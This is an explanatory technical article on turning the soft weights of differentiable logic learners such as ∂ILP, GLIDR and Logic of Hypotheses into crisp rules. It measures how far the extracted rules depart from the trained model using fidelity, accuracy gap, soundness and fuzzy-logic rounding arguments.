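# Turning soft learned logic into crisp rules, and how far the rules depart from the trained model

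## Soft rules, crisp rules and how to measure the difference

Differentiable logic systems are machine-learning models made of logical parts. Some learn if-then rules, and others learn circuits of logic gates such as AND and OR. All of them learn as a neural network does, by adjusting continuous numbers in small steps to reduce errors on the training data. They are appealing because a person should be able to read the result, check it, and perhaps prove something about it, which is hard with an ordinary network's weights.

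The trained model is a *soft model*. It holds a weight for every candidate rule, condition or gate, and its truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (between −1 and 1 in some systems). *Discretization* turns this model into *crisp rules*, in which every condition is either true or false, by keeping the candidates that matter and dropping the rest. The crisp rules can give different answers from the soft model.

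Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, according to the survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), and much of the vocabulary below comes from that work. Those networks had no logical structure, so the extracted rules were clearly approximations. A differentiable logic system already looks like rules before anyone discretizes it, which makes it easier to assume that discretization loses nothing.

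### One rule learner, before and after

Suppose a system has to learn when a footpath is slippery. Its inputs are three yes-or-no conditions: ice, rain and fallen leaves. The path is actually slippery when there is ice, or when rain falls on leaves. The system has three candidate rules, "slippery if ice", "slippery if rain" and "slippery if leaves", and training gives them weights of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.

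The *softmax* function turns these weights into shares that are positive and add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

Here the shares are 0.45 for ice, 0.35 for rain and 0.20 for leaves. For each path, the soft model adds up the shares of the candidates whose condition holds to get the soft truth value for "slippery". If this value is above the *decision threshold*, here 0.5, the model predicts a slippery path.

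*Argmax selection* discretizes by keeping the candidate with the largest weight and discarding the others (argmax returns the position of the largest number in a list). Here the selection leaves one crisp rule: the path is slippery if there is ice.

| Ice | Rain | Leaves | Soft truth value | Soft model | Crisp rule | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.00 | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | no | no | no |
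| no | yes | no | 0.35 | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.55 | **yes** | **no** | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.45 | **no** | **yes** | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.65 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |

The soft model predicts a slippery path whenever at least two of the three conditions hold. None of the three candidate crisp rules expresses this, so whichever one is chosen, its predictions will differ from the soft model's on some paths.

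Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, built a system from the same components, called differentiable inductive logic programming, but extracted rules differently. They kept every candidate whose share of the weight exceeded 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Here, their method would keep all three candidates and give "slippery if ice, rain or leaves", which disagrees with the soft model on three of the eight paths instead of two. The two methods give different rules because the weight is spread across the candidates. If nearly all of it had settled on one candidate, both methods would have returned the same rule.

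### Why not learn crisp rules directly?

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, uses the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and the soft model makes that rate available. If o is the soft truth value and vᵢ is 1 when candidate i fires and 0 when it doesn't, then o changes with weight wᵢ at the rate pᵢ(vᵢ − o). On the path with ice alone, o is 0.45 and should be higher. The rate there is about 0.25 for the ice weight and about −0.16 for the rain weight, so training should raise the ice weight and lower the rain weight.

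The crisp rule's slope is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. Raising the ice weight from 0.80 to 0.81 changes nothing, because argmax still picks ice. Lowering it past 0.55 flips the whole rule at once.

One can search over crisp rules without gradients. Evans and Grefenstette start with a formulation in which each candidate has an on/off flag and a solver looks for a setting of the flags that fits the examples. They replace the flags with weights partly so that the system can cope with mislabelled and ambiguous data. Another reason to use weights is that there can be too many combinations to search. In a logic gate network, every node must end up as one of the 16 possible two-input gates. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible networks at about 10 to the power of 462,382 for a design meant to recognize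 handwritten digits.

The weights have to become discrete again, also for practical reasons. A person could read the shares of three candidates directly, but not those of thousands feeding into one another. *GLIDR* (2025), which presents a learner of relational rules, notes that a symbolic solver cannot use soft rules until someone has extracted crisp ones. A chip also needs far less computation to run a fixed logic gate than a weighted blend of sixteen gates.

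*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) describes softmax as a differentiable approximation to argmax. Every weight is divided by the *temperature* τ before the formula is applied, and a lower τ makes the approximation closer. At a temperature of 0.1, the footpath shares become 0.92, 0.08 and almost nothing, and the soft model agrees with "slippery if ice" on all eight paths. At high temperatures, the shares drift towards a third each. However, lowering the temperature after training brings the model into agreement with the crisp rule by changing its answers on two of the paths, so the discrepancy is now between the original model and the cooled one. If the model is trained at a low temperature instead, its weights can adapt to it.

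### The measures

Run the soft model and the crisp rules on the same set of inputs, and compare both with the correct answers.

- The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy of the soft model minus the accuracy of the crisp rules. Papers on logic gate networks call it the discretization gap.
- The *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs on which the soft model and the crisp rules give different answers. The correct answers play no part in it.
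- *Fidelity* is one minus the disagreement rate.

The soft model and the crisp rule each get seven of the eight footpaths right, so the accuracy gap is zero. They disagree on two of the eight, so the disagreement rate is 25% and the fidelity is 75%.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. The 75% figure applies when all eight kinds of path are equally common. In a cold, dry spell on a well-swept path, nearly every icy morning is a case of ice alone, where the soft and crisp rules always disagree. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent* (2020), Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on an unseen test set, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A driving program's choices determine which situations it meets next, so a tree that differs in a few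 places can end up in situations that were rare in the test set.

Soundness and completeness cover all inputs, so they don't depend on a choice of inputs. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik) defines them for models that predict new facts from a set of known facts. The crisp rules are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from given ones. Rules are *sound* for a model if, on every dataset, they derive only facts that the model also predicts. They are *complete* if, on every dataset, they derive every fact that the model predicts. Rules with both properties are *faithful*.

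"Slippery if ice" is unsound because it derives a slippery path from ice alone, although the soft model does not predict one. It is also incomplete because it fails to derive the slippery path that the soft model predicts from rain on leaves. A single dataset can show that rules are unsound or incomplete, but no finite test can establish soundness or completeness for a model that accepts unlimited inputs, so a proof is needed. Rules can therefore reach 99.9% or even 100% fidelity on a large test set without being faithful.

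Papers use these terms inconsistently. The rule-extraction survey uses "completeness" for the share of examples that the rules cover. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that some authors use "completeness" to mean fidelity. It also distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which requires the rules to reach their predictions by the same process as the model. Fidelity here always means external fidelity.

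### Equal accuracy without agreement

The relation between the accuracy gap and the disagreement rate is simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the soft model is right, and b the share on which only the crisp rules are right. For a yes-or-no question, whenever the two disagree exactly one of them is right. So

accuracy gap = a − b, disagreement rate = a + b.

The gap is what remains after the two kinds of change cancel, so the disagreement rate is at least the absolute value of the gap. It is at most the sum of the two error rates, because every disagreement involves at least one wrong answer. Both limits still hold when questions have more than two possible answers, although the model and the rules can then also disagree by giving different wrong answers.

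If a soft model and crisp rules are each 90% accurate, the accuracy gap between them is zero. Their disagreement can still range from none, if they make the same mistakes, to 20% of inputs, if their mistakes do not overlap at all.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a version of the upper limit and gives an example that reaches it, in which four classifiers are each right on 75 of 100 points and any two of them disagree on 50. On data about whether defendants reoffend, the paper reports a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. This is a worst case, because the search was for the competing classifier that disagreed most with the best one. Crisp rules start from the soft model, so they should usually disagree with it less than this.

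Evidence on how a model differs from its rounded copy comes from a neighbouring field, language-model compression, where engineers store weights at lower precision to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that accuracy usually moved by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers changed, and up to 13.6% with some methods. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different items right in 128 of those 145. Across the collection, the median share of items that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy.

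In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on a set of mathematics problems. From one version to the other, 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled in the score, although the versions differed in correctness on 17.66% of the problems. Singh picked this case for its clarity, and it is the most extreme of eight. Language models are not logic learners, so there is no reason to expect the factor of five to carry over to crisp rules, but opposite changes also cancel when crisp rules are scored for accuracy.

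The disagreement rate also determines how many test items are needed to show that two models have similar accuracy. Singh uses a standard formula for this. With the usual error rates, and assuming no true difference in accuracy, showing that the accuracies lie within a margin m of each other takes roughly 6.2 × d / m² items, where d is the disagreement rate and both d and m are fractions. Showing that the crisp rules match the soft model's accuracy to within one percentage point therefore takes about 6,200 items at 10% disagreement and about 620 at 1%.

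Most papers on differentiable logic report only the accuracy gap. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) defines its "discretization error" as the difference in accuracy between the two modes, and finds that it is substantial early in training and very small late. Disagreement is probably also small by then because each gate's weight has settled almost entirely on one choice, though the small accuracy gap alone would not show this. Yousefi and colleagues, who study the discretization gap specifically, measure it as the absolute difference between the two accuracies, so their measure doesn't show which mode is more accurate. Work on rules for knowledge graphs (large collections of facts about how things are related) has often measured less than this. Tena Cucala and colleagues complain that papers in that area judged the rules by reading them and claimed without justification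 that the rules "explain" the model.

### Where the answers come apart

The footpath rule went wrong because argmax selection kept only one candidate from a mixture that used all three. This also happens with real learners. *GLIDR* shows a learned rule for *niece* that is somewhere between an uncle's niece and an aunt's niece, and keeping only the top candidate in each slot forces a choice between them. Rounding truth values causes a separate problem. If a system computes AND by multiplying, two conditions at 0.7 give 0.49, which falls below a threshold of 0.5, but rounding each condition to "true" first makes the AND true. Replacing a weighted node with a single AND or OR can also change the result, because a node that adds up weighted conditions can require any two out of three, which neither connective can express. Finally, Tena Cucala and colleagues show that Neural-LP, a rule learner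 for knowledge graphs, can predict a fact because a rule's conditions match the data in two different ways, when one match would not have been enough. A Datalog rule depends only on whether there is a match, so no choice of weights or thresholds during extraction can recover the count.

### Rules that describe and rules that act

How much this difference matters depends on whether the soft model stays in use after discretization. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that researchers had been confusing the goal of understanding a trained network that will stay in use with the goal of using a network to produce an accurate, readable system. The prevailing standard at the time required extracted rules to score well on both fidelity and accuracy, and Zhou showed why this cannot work in general. When the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy and rules that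 correct it lose fidelity, so no set of rules can score perfectly on both unless the network is perfect.

In differentiable logic, people either use the soft model's predictions and treat the crisp rules as a description of that model, or use the crisp rules to make predictions and discard the soft model after extracting the rules from it.

When the rules are meant to describe the soft model, the relevant measure is the disagreement rate on the inputs the model will actually receive. Soundness and completeness matter if someone wants to draw conclusions about every input. The accuracy of the rules does not matter for this purpose. Bewley restates Zhou's argument for current work on explaining AI systems, and adds that it is actively bad for the rules to be more accurate than the model, because they may then hide the model's weaknesses from people trying to understand it.

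When the crisp rules make the decisions in place of the soft model, they should be judged by their own accuracy, and the accuracy gap is the accuracy lost to discretization. Logic gate networks are an example, since the discrete network is the one that runs on the hardware. Disagreement with the discarded soft model does no harm in itself, but it means that any check run on that model, such as an audit of particular cases, has to be repeated on the crisp rules, even if overall accuracy has not changed.

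Suppose the footpath system switches on a warning sign. If the crisp rule controls the sign, the town gets a three-word rule and loses no accuracy by discretizing. If the soft model controls the sign and the town posts the rule beside it as an explanation, walkers who have read the rule will expect a warning on a dry, frosty, well-swept morning, but the sign will stay off.

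## Choosing clauses from a weighted mixture

Differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP) generates its own candidate rules about relations between things, whereas the footpath learner was given three rules about a single path. ∂ILP applies its rules repeatedly, so a conclusion from one round can be a premise in the next. An unsettled weight can therefore affect a whole chain of conclusions.

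### From templates to a program

A rule, or *clause*, has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever everything in the body holds. Evans and Grefenstette work through a small example that we can picture as four stations, a, b, c and d, with direct trains from a to b, b to c and c to d. The system has to learn reach(X, Y), which holds if a passenger can get from X to Y in any number of rides.

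The user supplies *templates*, which limit what a clause may look like. A template sets how many extra variables the body may contain and whether the body may mention relations that the system is still learning. ∂ILP then writes out every clause that fits, with exactly two conditions in each body and no names of particular stations, and drops circular and duplicate clauses. Here one template yields 8 clauses. Another, which allows one extra variable and the use of reach itself, yields 58. The correct program takes one clause from each (leaving out a repeated condition in the first):

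reach(X, Y) ← train(X, Y)

reach(X, Y) ← train(X, Z), reach(Z, Y)

The second clause is *recursive*, because reach appears in its own body.

The discrete version that Evans and Grefenstette start from has 66 on/off flags here, one per clause, and exactly one flag per template must be on. This is a satisfiability problem, in which a solver searches for flag settings that let the chosen clauses derive every positive example and no negative one. The flags are discrete from the start, so the user gets the same program that fit the training examples. However, a single mislabelled example can mean that no setting works.

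∂ILP replaces the flags with weights. Evans and Grefenstette first tried one weight per clause, but that version couldn't escape poor solutions on the harder tasks. They moved to one weight for each *pair* of clauses, one clause from each template, which makes 8 × 58 = 464 weights for the stations. A softmax turns these into shares. The model then reasons in rounds, a soft version of what logicians call forward chaining:

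1. Every given fact starts at 1 and every other possible fact at 0.
2. Each pair of clauses computes a value for every fact it could derive. It multiplies the values of the two conditions in a body (other fuzzy logics use other formulas for AND). If there are several ways to derive the fact, the largest value counts.
3. The model averages these values over all the pairs, weighted by their shares.
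4. The average y merges with the fact's old value x by the formula x + y − xy, and the next round starts from step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, training compares the soft values with the labels and adjusts the weights. When training ends, Evans and Grefenstette apply their 0.1 cut-off, while later work selects the clauses with the largest weights.

They also compute the entropy of the shares, which is zero when a single choice holds all the weight. On tasks without mislabelled data, they report zero entropy whenever training avoids getting stuck. Mislabelled data can leave the entropy above zero. They observe that a clear rule is sometimes easier to find when all the labels are wrong than when half are, because a learner trained on "even" with every label flipped learns "odd".

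### One fact, three clauses

Suppose a system is learning who knows whom, and training leaves three candidate clauses. Under clause 1, two people know each other if they work together. Under clause 2, they know each other if they live on the same street, and under clause 3, if they went to the same school. Clause 1 has a share of 0.4, and the other two have 0.3 each. (In ∂ILP each candidate would be a pair of clauses, but the arithmetic is the same.) After one round of inference, a fact's soft value is the sum of the shares of the clauses that support it, and the cutoff for treating the fact as true is 0.5.

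Ann and Bob live on the same street and went to the same school. Their value is 0.6, so the soft model predicts that they know each other. Argmax selection keeps only clause 1, so it loses this prediction. Carl and Dina work together and have nothing else in common. Their value is 0.4, so the soft model makes no prediction, but clause 1 on its own predicts that they know each other.

Joining all three clauses by OR restores Ann and Bob but still gets Carl and Dina wrong, and it adds everyone who shares only a street or only a school. Bold type marks the disagreements with the soft model:

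| Clauses that support the fact | Soft value | Soft model | Clause 1 | Clause 1 or 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0.4 | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| 2 | 0.3 | no | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| 3 | 0.3 | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
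| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A *threshold* on the shares keeps all three clauses if it is below 0.3, only clause 1 if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, and none if it is higher. *Top-p* extraction keeps the largest shares until they add up to at least p. With p at 0.25 it keeps clause 1, at 0.6 it keeps clause 1 and one of the other two, and at 0.9 it keeps all three. None of these settings reproduces the soft model. A crisp program with a clause for each way of sharing two things does reproduce it, but selecting from the original candidates can't produce that program.

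If one clause holds more than half of the weight, even just 0.51, argmax selection agrees with the soft model on every fact. When that clause applies, its weight alone lifts the value above 0.5, and when it doesn't, the other clauses together cannot reach 0.5. This guarantee depends on a single round, a cutoff of 0.5 and conditions that are either true or false.

### Slots that stay split

*GLIDR* describes a learner that chooses relations within a rule. It starts from a blank rule with a fixed number of variables and a slot for each pair of them, so four variables give six slots. Each slot has its own softmax over the relations in the knowledge graph, their inverses and a filler that is always true and so imposes no condition. If a slot doesn't settle on one option, the model adds up the facts of all the relations with weight there, and the slot behaves roughly like an OR.

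Argmax extraction puts the highest-weighted relation in each slot. Top-p extraction joins the leading relations by OR, but leaves the slot empty if the filler is among them. Raising p can therefore loosen a condition or delete it. In a well-converged model, the two methods usually give the same rule. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, who built GLIDR, compared heuristics on their learned rules and found that none worked best for all of them. They suggest searching for a good extraction instead.

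Even an OR does not fix the *niece* rule. Its split slot allows either aunt or uncle, but the rule also requires that person to be somebody's brother, so the aunt option can never be satisfied. Johnson and colleagues extracted the rule with p at 0.25. If their method counts shares as in the example above, no single relation in that slot held as much as a quarter of the weight.

They also measured how much extraction reduced performance on three knowledge graphs: Family (western kinship terms), Kinships (kinship terms of Alyawarra speakers in central Australia) and UMLS (biomedical concepts). The system ranked candidates for the missing person or concept in each fact. Hits@1 is the share of queries where the right answer came first, and mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the right answer. The figures are means over ten training runs.

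| Dataset | Hits@1, soft model | Hits@1, extracted rules (p = 0.25) | Mean reciprocal rank, soft model | Mean reciprocal rank, extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kinships | 73.5% | 61.7% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 87.8% | 71.2% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Extraction lowered Hits@1 by between 12 and 25 percentage points. On Family, the standard deviation between runs also rose, from 0.7 points for the soft models to 4.8 for the extracted rules.

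The exact scores may be unreliable, because mean reciprocal rank is lower than Hits@1 in all six comparisons. It can't be lower if both are computed the same way, since every query with the right answer in first place counts as 1 in both measures. The discrepancy is perhaps because ties were handled differently for the two measures. Both still fall substantially, so the loss is probably real.

GLIDR's extracted rules were also not fully crisp in use. GLIDR learned eight rules for each relation and ranked candidates by a weighted vote among them, both before and after extraction. A plain yes-or-no program would not include that vote. The extracted rules still did better on Hits@1 than the best competing rule-only methods did with soft scores, at 61.7% against 49.5% on Kinships and 71.2% against 66.0% on UMLS, but they fell well behind on Family.

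### What repeated inference adds

GLIDR looks up every condition among the stored facts, so it never uses one conclusion to derive another. ∂ILP does build on earlier conclusions, over several rounds of inference, and it applies the same clause weights in every round.

After one round, the value for Carl and Dina is 0.4. In the second round, clause 1 contributes another 0.4, and the merging formula gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, so the soft model predicts that they know each other. The value for people who share only a street rises from 0.3 to 0.51. After two rounds, the soft model accepts every fact that any of the three clauses supports. The OR of all three, which was the worst match after one round, is now an exact match, and clause 1 alone is wrong in three of the eight cases instead of two. Over 25 rounds, a clause with a share of 0.05 can lift a fact to 0.72. Crisp rules like these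 derive everything they can in the first round, so extra rounds don't change their results.

Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, built a successor, δILP2, that merges rounds by taking the larger of the old and new values, so a fact at 0.4 stays at 0.4. They changed the original formula because it produces vanishingly small gradients over many rounds. Evans and Grefenstette had tried taking the larger value and rejected it, also because of gradients. On one task about even and odd numbers, it cut the share of successful runs from 100% to 34%.

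Taking the larger value stops the build-up from repetition, but recursion can still push the values of true facts below the cut. Suppose a program defines even numbers with two clauses, one saying that zero is even and the other that a number is even if it is two more than an even number. This pair of clauses has a share of 0.9, and the other 0.1 belongs to clauses that never apply. Zero gets 0.9, and each later even number gets 0.9 times the value of the one before it. Ten gets 0.53 and passes the cut, but twelve gets 0.48 and fails. A test on the numbers up to ten would therefore show perfect agreement between the soft model and the crisp program, even though the soft model wrongly rejects every even number above ten and the crisp program correctly accepts them.

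Errors can also build up in the other direction. If the stray 0.1 belongs to a clause that makes every number after 0 even, then 1 gets a value of 0.1, 3 gets 0.19, and the values for odd numbers keep rising until 13 reaches 0.52 and wrongly counts as even.

More than half of the weight is therefore no longer enough. If the clauses holding the rest of the weight never apply, a conclusion that needs n applications of the chosen clauses in a row stays above 0.5 only if their share exceeds 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.93 for ten applications and 0.97 for 25.

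### How often training ends in a correct program

Evans and Grefenstette ran ∂ILP 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, with different random starting weights. They counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. All 200 runs succeeded on 11 of the tasks. On the hardest task, recognizing multiples of three, 10% succeeded. They measured the error on the soft model with its learned weights, so the success rates don't show how many of the extracted programs were right. Evans and Grefenstette argue that failed runs aren't a serious problem, because one can train the system perhaps a hundred times and keep the run with the lowest training loss, though that loss is also computed on the soft model.

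Purgał and colleagues scored the two separately. A run is "fuzzily correct" if its soft answers on unseen data are right. It is "correct" if the program with the highest weights also gives the right answers under ordinary true-or-false logic. They tested δILP2 this way and reran ∂ILP with looser templates that reveal less about the solution. Each cell in this selection of their tasks gives the percentage of runs with right soft answers, followed by the percentage with a right program:

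| Task | ∂ILP (rerun) | δILP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Even number | 94 / 70 | 99 / 92 |
| Multiple of three | 0 / 0 | 97 / 91 |
| Less than or equal | 100 / 100 | 31 / 30 |
| Member of a list | 100 / 84 | 19 / 17 |
| Edge in either direction | 100 / 19 | 94 / 94 |
| Connected in a graph | 100 / 24 | 41 / 40 |
| Next to a red node | 90 / 46 | 99 / 94 |
| Has two children | 100 / 61 | 100 / 74 |

The rerun of ∂ILP found correct soft answers in at least some runs on ten tasks. With those tasks weighted equally, about 71% of the runs with correct soft answers also gave a correct program, compared with about 94% for δILP2 on the same tasks. However, δILP2 solved "less than or equal" and list membership far less often than the ∂ILP rerun did, so it isn't the better learner on every task.

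The task with the largest difference, "edge in either direction", needs two clauses, one for each direction. The merging formula probably explains its 19%. Suppose the weight is split equally between a candidate that covers only forward edges and one that covers only backward edges. Each edge gets a value of 0.5 in the first round and practically 1 after 25 rounds, the number Purgał and colleagues used. The soft answers are then nearly perfect and the loss is close to zero, so training doesn't favour either candidate unless a penalty pushes the weights towards whole numbers. Argmax selection returns only one of the two clauses, whereas a threshold of 0.1 would keep both and produce the correct program.

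Under δILP2's merging rule, the same split would leave every edge at 0.5, a large error that training would continue to correct. This may partly explain why δILP2's programs match its soft answers more often. But δILP2 also puts weights on the individual conditions in a clause and trains with up to 150 templates, many more than the task needs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the merging rule.

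The rerun also tested ∂ILP under harder conditions than the original experiments. It trained for 2,000 steps instead of 6,000 and stopped early once the loss reached 0.001, so the weights had less time to settle. The looser templates also made a large difference. On the task of finding a list's length, 92.5% of the original runs succeeded, but none of the rerun's did. The 19% is therefore not an estimate for ∂ILP as Evans and Grefenstette ran it, and their report of zero entropy may well hold for their own templates.

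Purgał and colleagues found that soft solutions that don't correspond to a correct program typically generalize worse. They work under training conditions, such as the same number of rounds, but fail on unseen input. Keeping the soft model may therefore be a poor alternative when the extracted program fails.

It is safer to run each extracted program on the training examples and discard the runs where it fails. In the rerun of ∂ILP, this check would have caught nearly every bad program, because almost all the programs that were right on the training data were also right on the test data. It would have worked less well for δILP2 on the task of finding nodes on a cycle, where 90% of the programs were right on the training data but only 19% were right on the test data. The soft answers also scored 19% on the test data, so those programs failed because the model had overfitted, and discretization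 contributed little.

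## Rounding truth values: which fuzzy logics preserve the answer

Even after a learner has selected a single formula, discretization can change the formula's answers because its conditions may have soft truth values. A neural network given a photograph of a path might assign "icy" a value of 0.7, and a conclusion from an earlier rule can be soft too. The soft model rounds only its final result, whereas the crisp rule rounds every condition first. Whether both orders give the same answer depends on the arithmetic used for AND, OR and NOT.

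### Three versions of AND

A *fuzzy logic* extends AND, OR and NOT to truth values between 0 and 1. Learning systems mostly use one of three fuzzy logics, and usually compute NOT a as 1 − a whichever one they use.

| Logic | a AND b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |

All three match ordinary logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1. In between, they can differ a lot. Bold type marks the values that fall on the wrong side of 0.5:

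| Formula | Answer if rounded first | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 AND 0.7 | true | 0.7 | **0.49** | **0.4** |
| AND of seven conditions at 0.9 | true | 0.9 | **0.48** | **0.3** |
| 0.3 OR 0.3 | false | 0.3 | **0.51** | **0.6** |

Seven conditions that are each very probably true can therefore count as false together under product logic. Longer rules are more prone to this error, as longer chains of deductions were in ∂ILP. If all seven conditions have the same truth value, that value must exceed about 0.906 for their conjunction to stay above 0.5 under product logic, and about 0.929 under Łukasiewicz logic.

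Learned weights cause the same problem, because many systems treat a weight as one more condition. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, give an example with two candidates, a and b, and the formula

(w_a AND a) OR (w_b AND b)

The weights are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the truth values are 0.7 for a and 0 for b. Under product logic the formula comes to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the soft model's answer is no. Rounding first makes both w_a and a true, so the crisp rule's answer is yes. Argmax selection picked the candidate with the larger weight here, and the answer still changed. (Work on logic gate networks separates these two sources of error, selection and computation.)

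### Why minimum and maximum are safe

With minimum, maximum and 1 − x, the order of rounding and computing makes no difference. The proof checks each operation, for values other than exactly 0.5:

- 1 − x is above 0.5 exactly when x is below 0.5.
- min(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when both x and y are above 0.5.
- max(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of x and y is above 0.5.

These are the ordinary rules for NOT, AND and OR. A longer formula nests the same operations, so the same argument applies to each step, starting with the innermost. No step can introduce a value of 0.5, because each operation returns either one of its inputs or one minus its input.

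The proof fails at exactly 0.5, because NOT 0.5 is also 0.5. A condition and its negation would then both round to true or both round to false. Bizzaro and Daniele regard this as a technicality, since a continuous value almost never equals 0.5.

Whether rounding preserves the answer depends on the negation as much as the minimum. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) lists the textbook definitions, in which Gödel's NOT returns 1 if its input is 0 and otherwise returns 0. NOT 0.3 is therefore 0, or false, but rounding 0.3 first makes the answer true. The textbook "if a then b" can also change the answer. It returns 1 when a is at most b and otherwise returns b, so with a at 0.4 and b at 0.3 it gives 0.3, which rounds to false. Rounding first gives "if false then false", which is true. Bizzaro and Daniele leave out "if" for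 simplicity and suggest writing it as "NOT a, OR b", which gives 0.6 here and rounds to true.

### From safe arithmetic to a rule learner

Logic of Hypotheses is a language for writing down a formula with some parts still undecided. Its *choice operator* lists several candidates, of which the final formula will contain exactly one. To train the formula, Bizzaro and Daniele replace each choice with an OR of weighted candidates, as in their example above, and compute everything with minimum and maximum. They obtain the weights in three steps:

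1. Each candidate has a learned number z, which can take any value.
2. The model subtracts the mean of the two largest z's from all of them, which leaves only the largest above zero.
3. A sigmoid function turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 0.5, so exactly one weight is above 0.5.

With a temperature of 1, this procedure turns the footpath learner's numbers (0.80 for ice, 0.55 for rain and 0 for leaves) into weights of 0.53, 0.47 and 0.34. When only rain and leaves are present, the largest weight is rain's 0.47, so the soft model predicts a safe path. The crisp rule "slippery if ice" gives the same answer here and on the other seven paths. With the same weights, product logic would give rain and leaves a value of 0.65, and its prediction would differ from the crisp rule's.

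Under minimum and maximum, no setting of these weights can reproduce the "any two of three" behaviour of the original footpath model. Extracting crisp rules loses nothing because the soft model could never mix its candidates.

The theorem is that, for any formula and any soft values (including the weights) other than 0.5, rounding the formula's value gives the same answer as evaluating the formula on the rounded values. The extracted formula therefore matches the soft model's rounded output on every input, at any point in training. The formula can still be wrong, on the same inputs as the soft model.

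The guarantee covers only yes-or-no answers, not the soft values. Two paths at 0.53 and 0.95 both become "true", so a user who ranks cases by soft value loses the ranking.

Questions with more than two possible answers are also a problem. Bizzaro and Daniele learn one formula per class and then shift the outputs, as they do the weights, so that exactly one is above 0.5. They state that the model behaves identically before and after discretization, but the theorem doesn't establish this for the shifted outputs. If two classes have values of 0.8 and 0.6, the shift leaves only the first above 0.5. The crisp formulas make both true, so something else would have to break the tie.

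Finally, the language is propositional: it handles fixed yes-or-no conditions and has no variables that stand for people or stations. Bizzaro and Daniele suggest extending it by taking a minimum or maximum over all the objects a variable could stand for, though the number of combinations grows quickly. (Some knowledge-graph models already take a maximum over matches where others take a sum.)

### The cost in training

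A minimum passes gradient only to its smallest input, and a maximum only to its largest. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) calls such functions *single-passing* and proves that nesting them gives another single-passing function. Each training example therefore adjusts only one value in a formula, however long the formula is.

Product logic spreads the signal more widely. In an AND of seven conditions at 0.9, the slope with respect to each condition is 0.53. The slopes shrink when the conditions are less certain, falling to 0.016 with all seven at 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic does worst. Its AND has zero slope wherever its value is zero, and for n conditions with values picked at random, the value is above zero with probability only 1/n!, or one in 5,040 for seven conditions. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compared the three logics for training networks with given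 logical knowledge, and product logic generally performed best.

An AND is easier to train if it is smooth, but no AND that is smooth everywhere can both always round correctly and return x when both inputs are x. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) prove this in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, which studies robots that learn to satisfy a logical specification. Their truth values are positive for true and negative for false, so rounding means reading the sign. If one input is 0 and the other is positive, the AND must be 0, because its sign changes as the first input crosses 0. The AND is therefore flat along both axes at the point where both inputs are 0, and a smooth function would have to be flat there in every direction. But the AND must rise to x when both inputs rise together from 0 to x, so it can't be smooth at that point.

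An AND that gives up some smoothness can have the right sign and also increase when any one of several equal inputs increases, so minimum is not the only safe choice. But these alternatives are not associative, so the soft value of a AND b AND c depends on how one groups the conditions.

### The Gödel trick

Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, show that when a formula is an AND of several OR clauses, each gradient step in training with minimum and maximum changes one variable in a clause that is currently false. These changes eventually flip the variable's truth value. Some satisfiability solvers search in the same way, and both methods get stuck.

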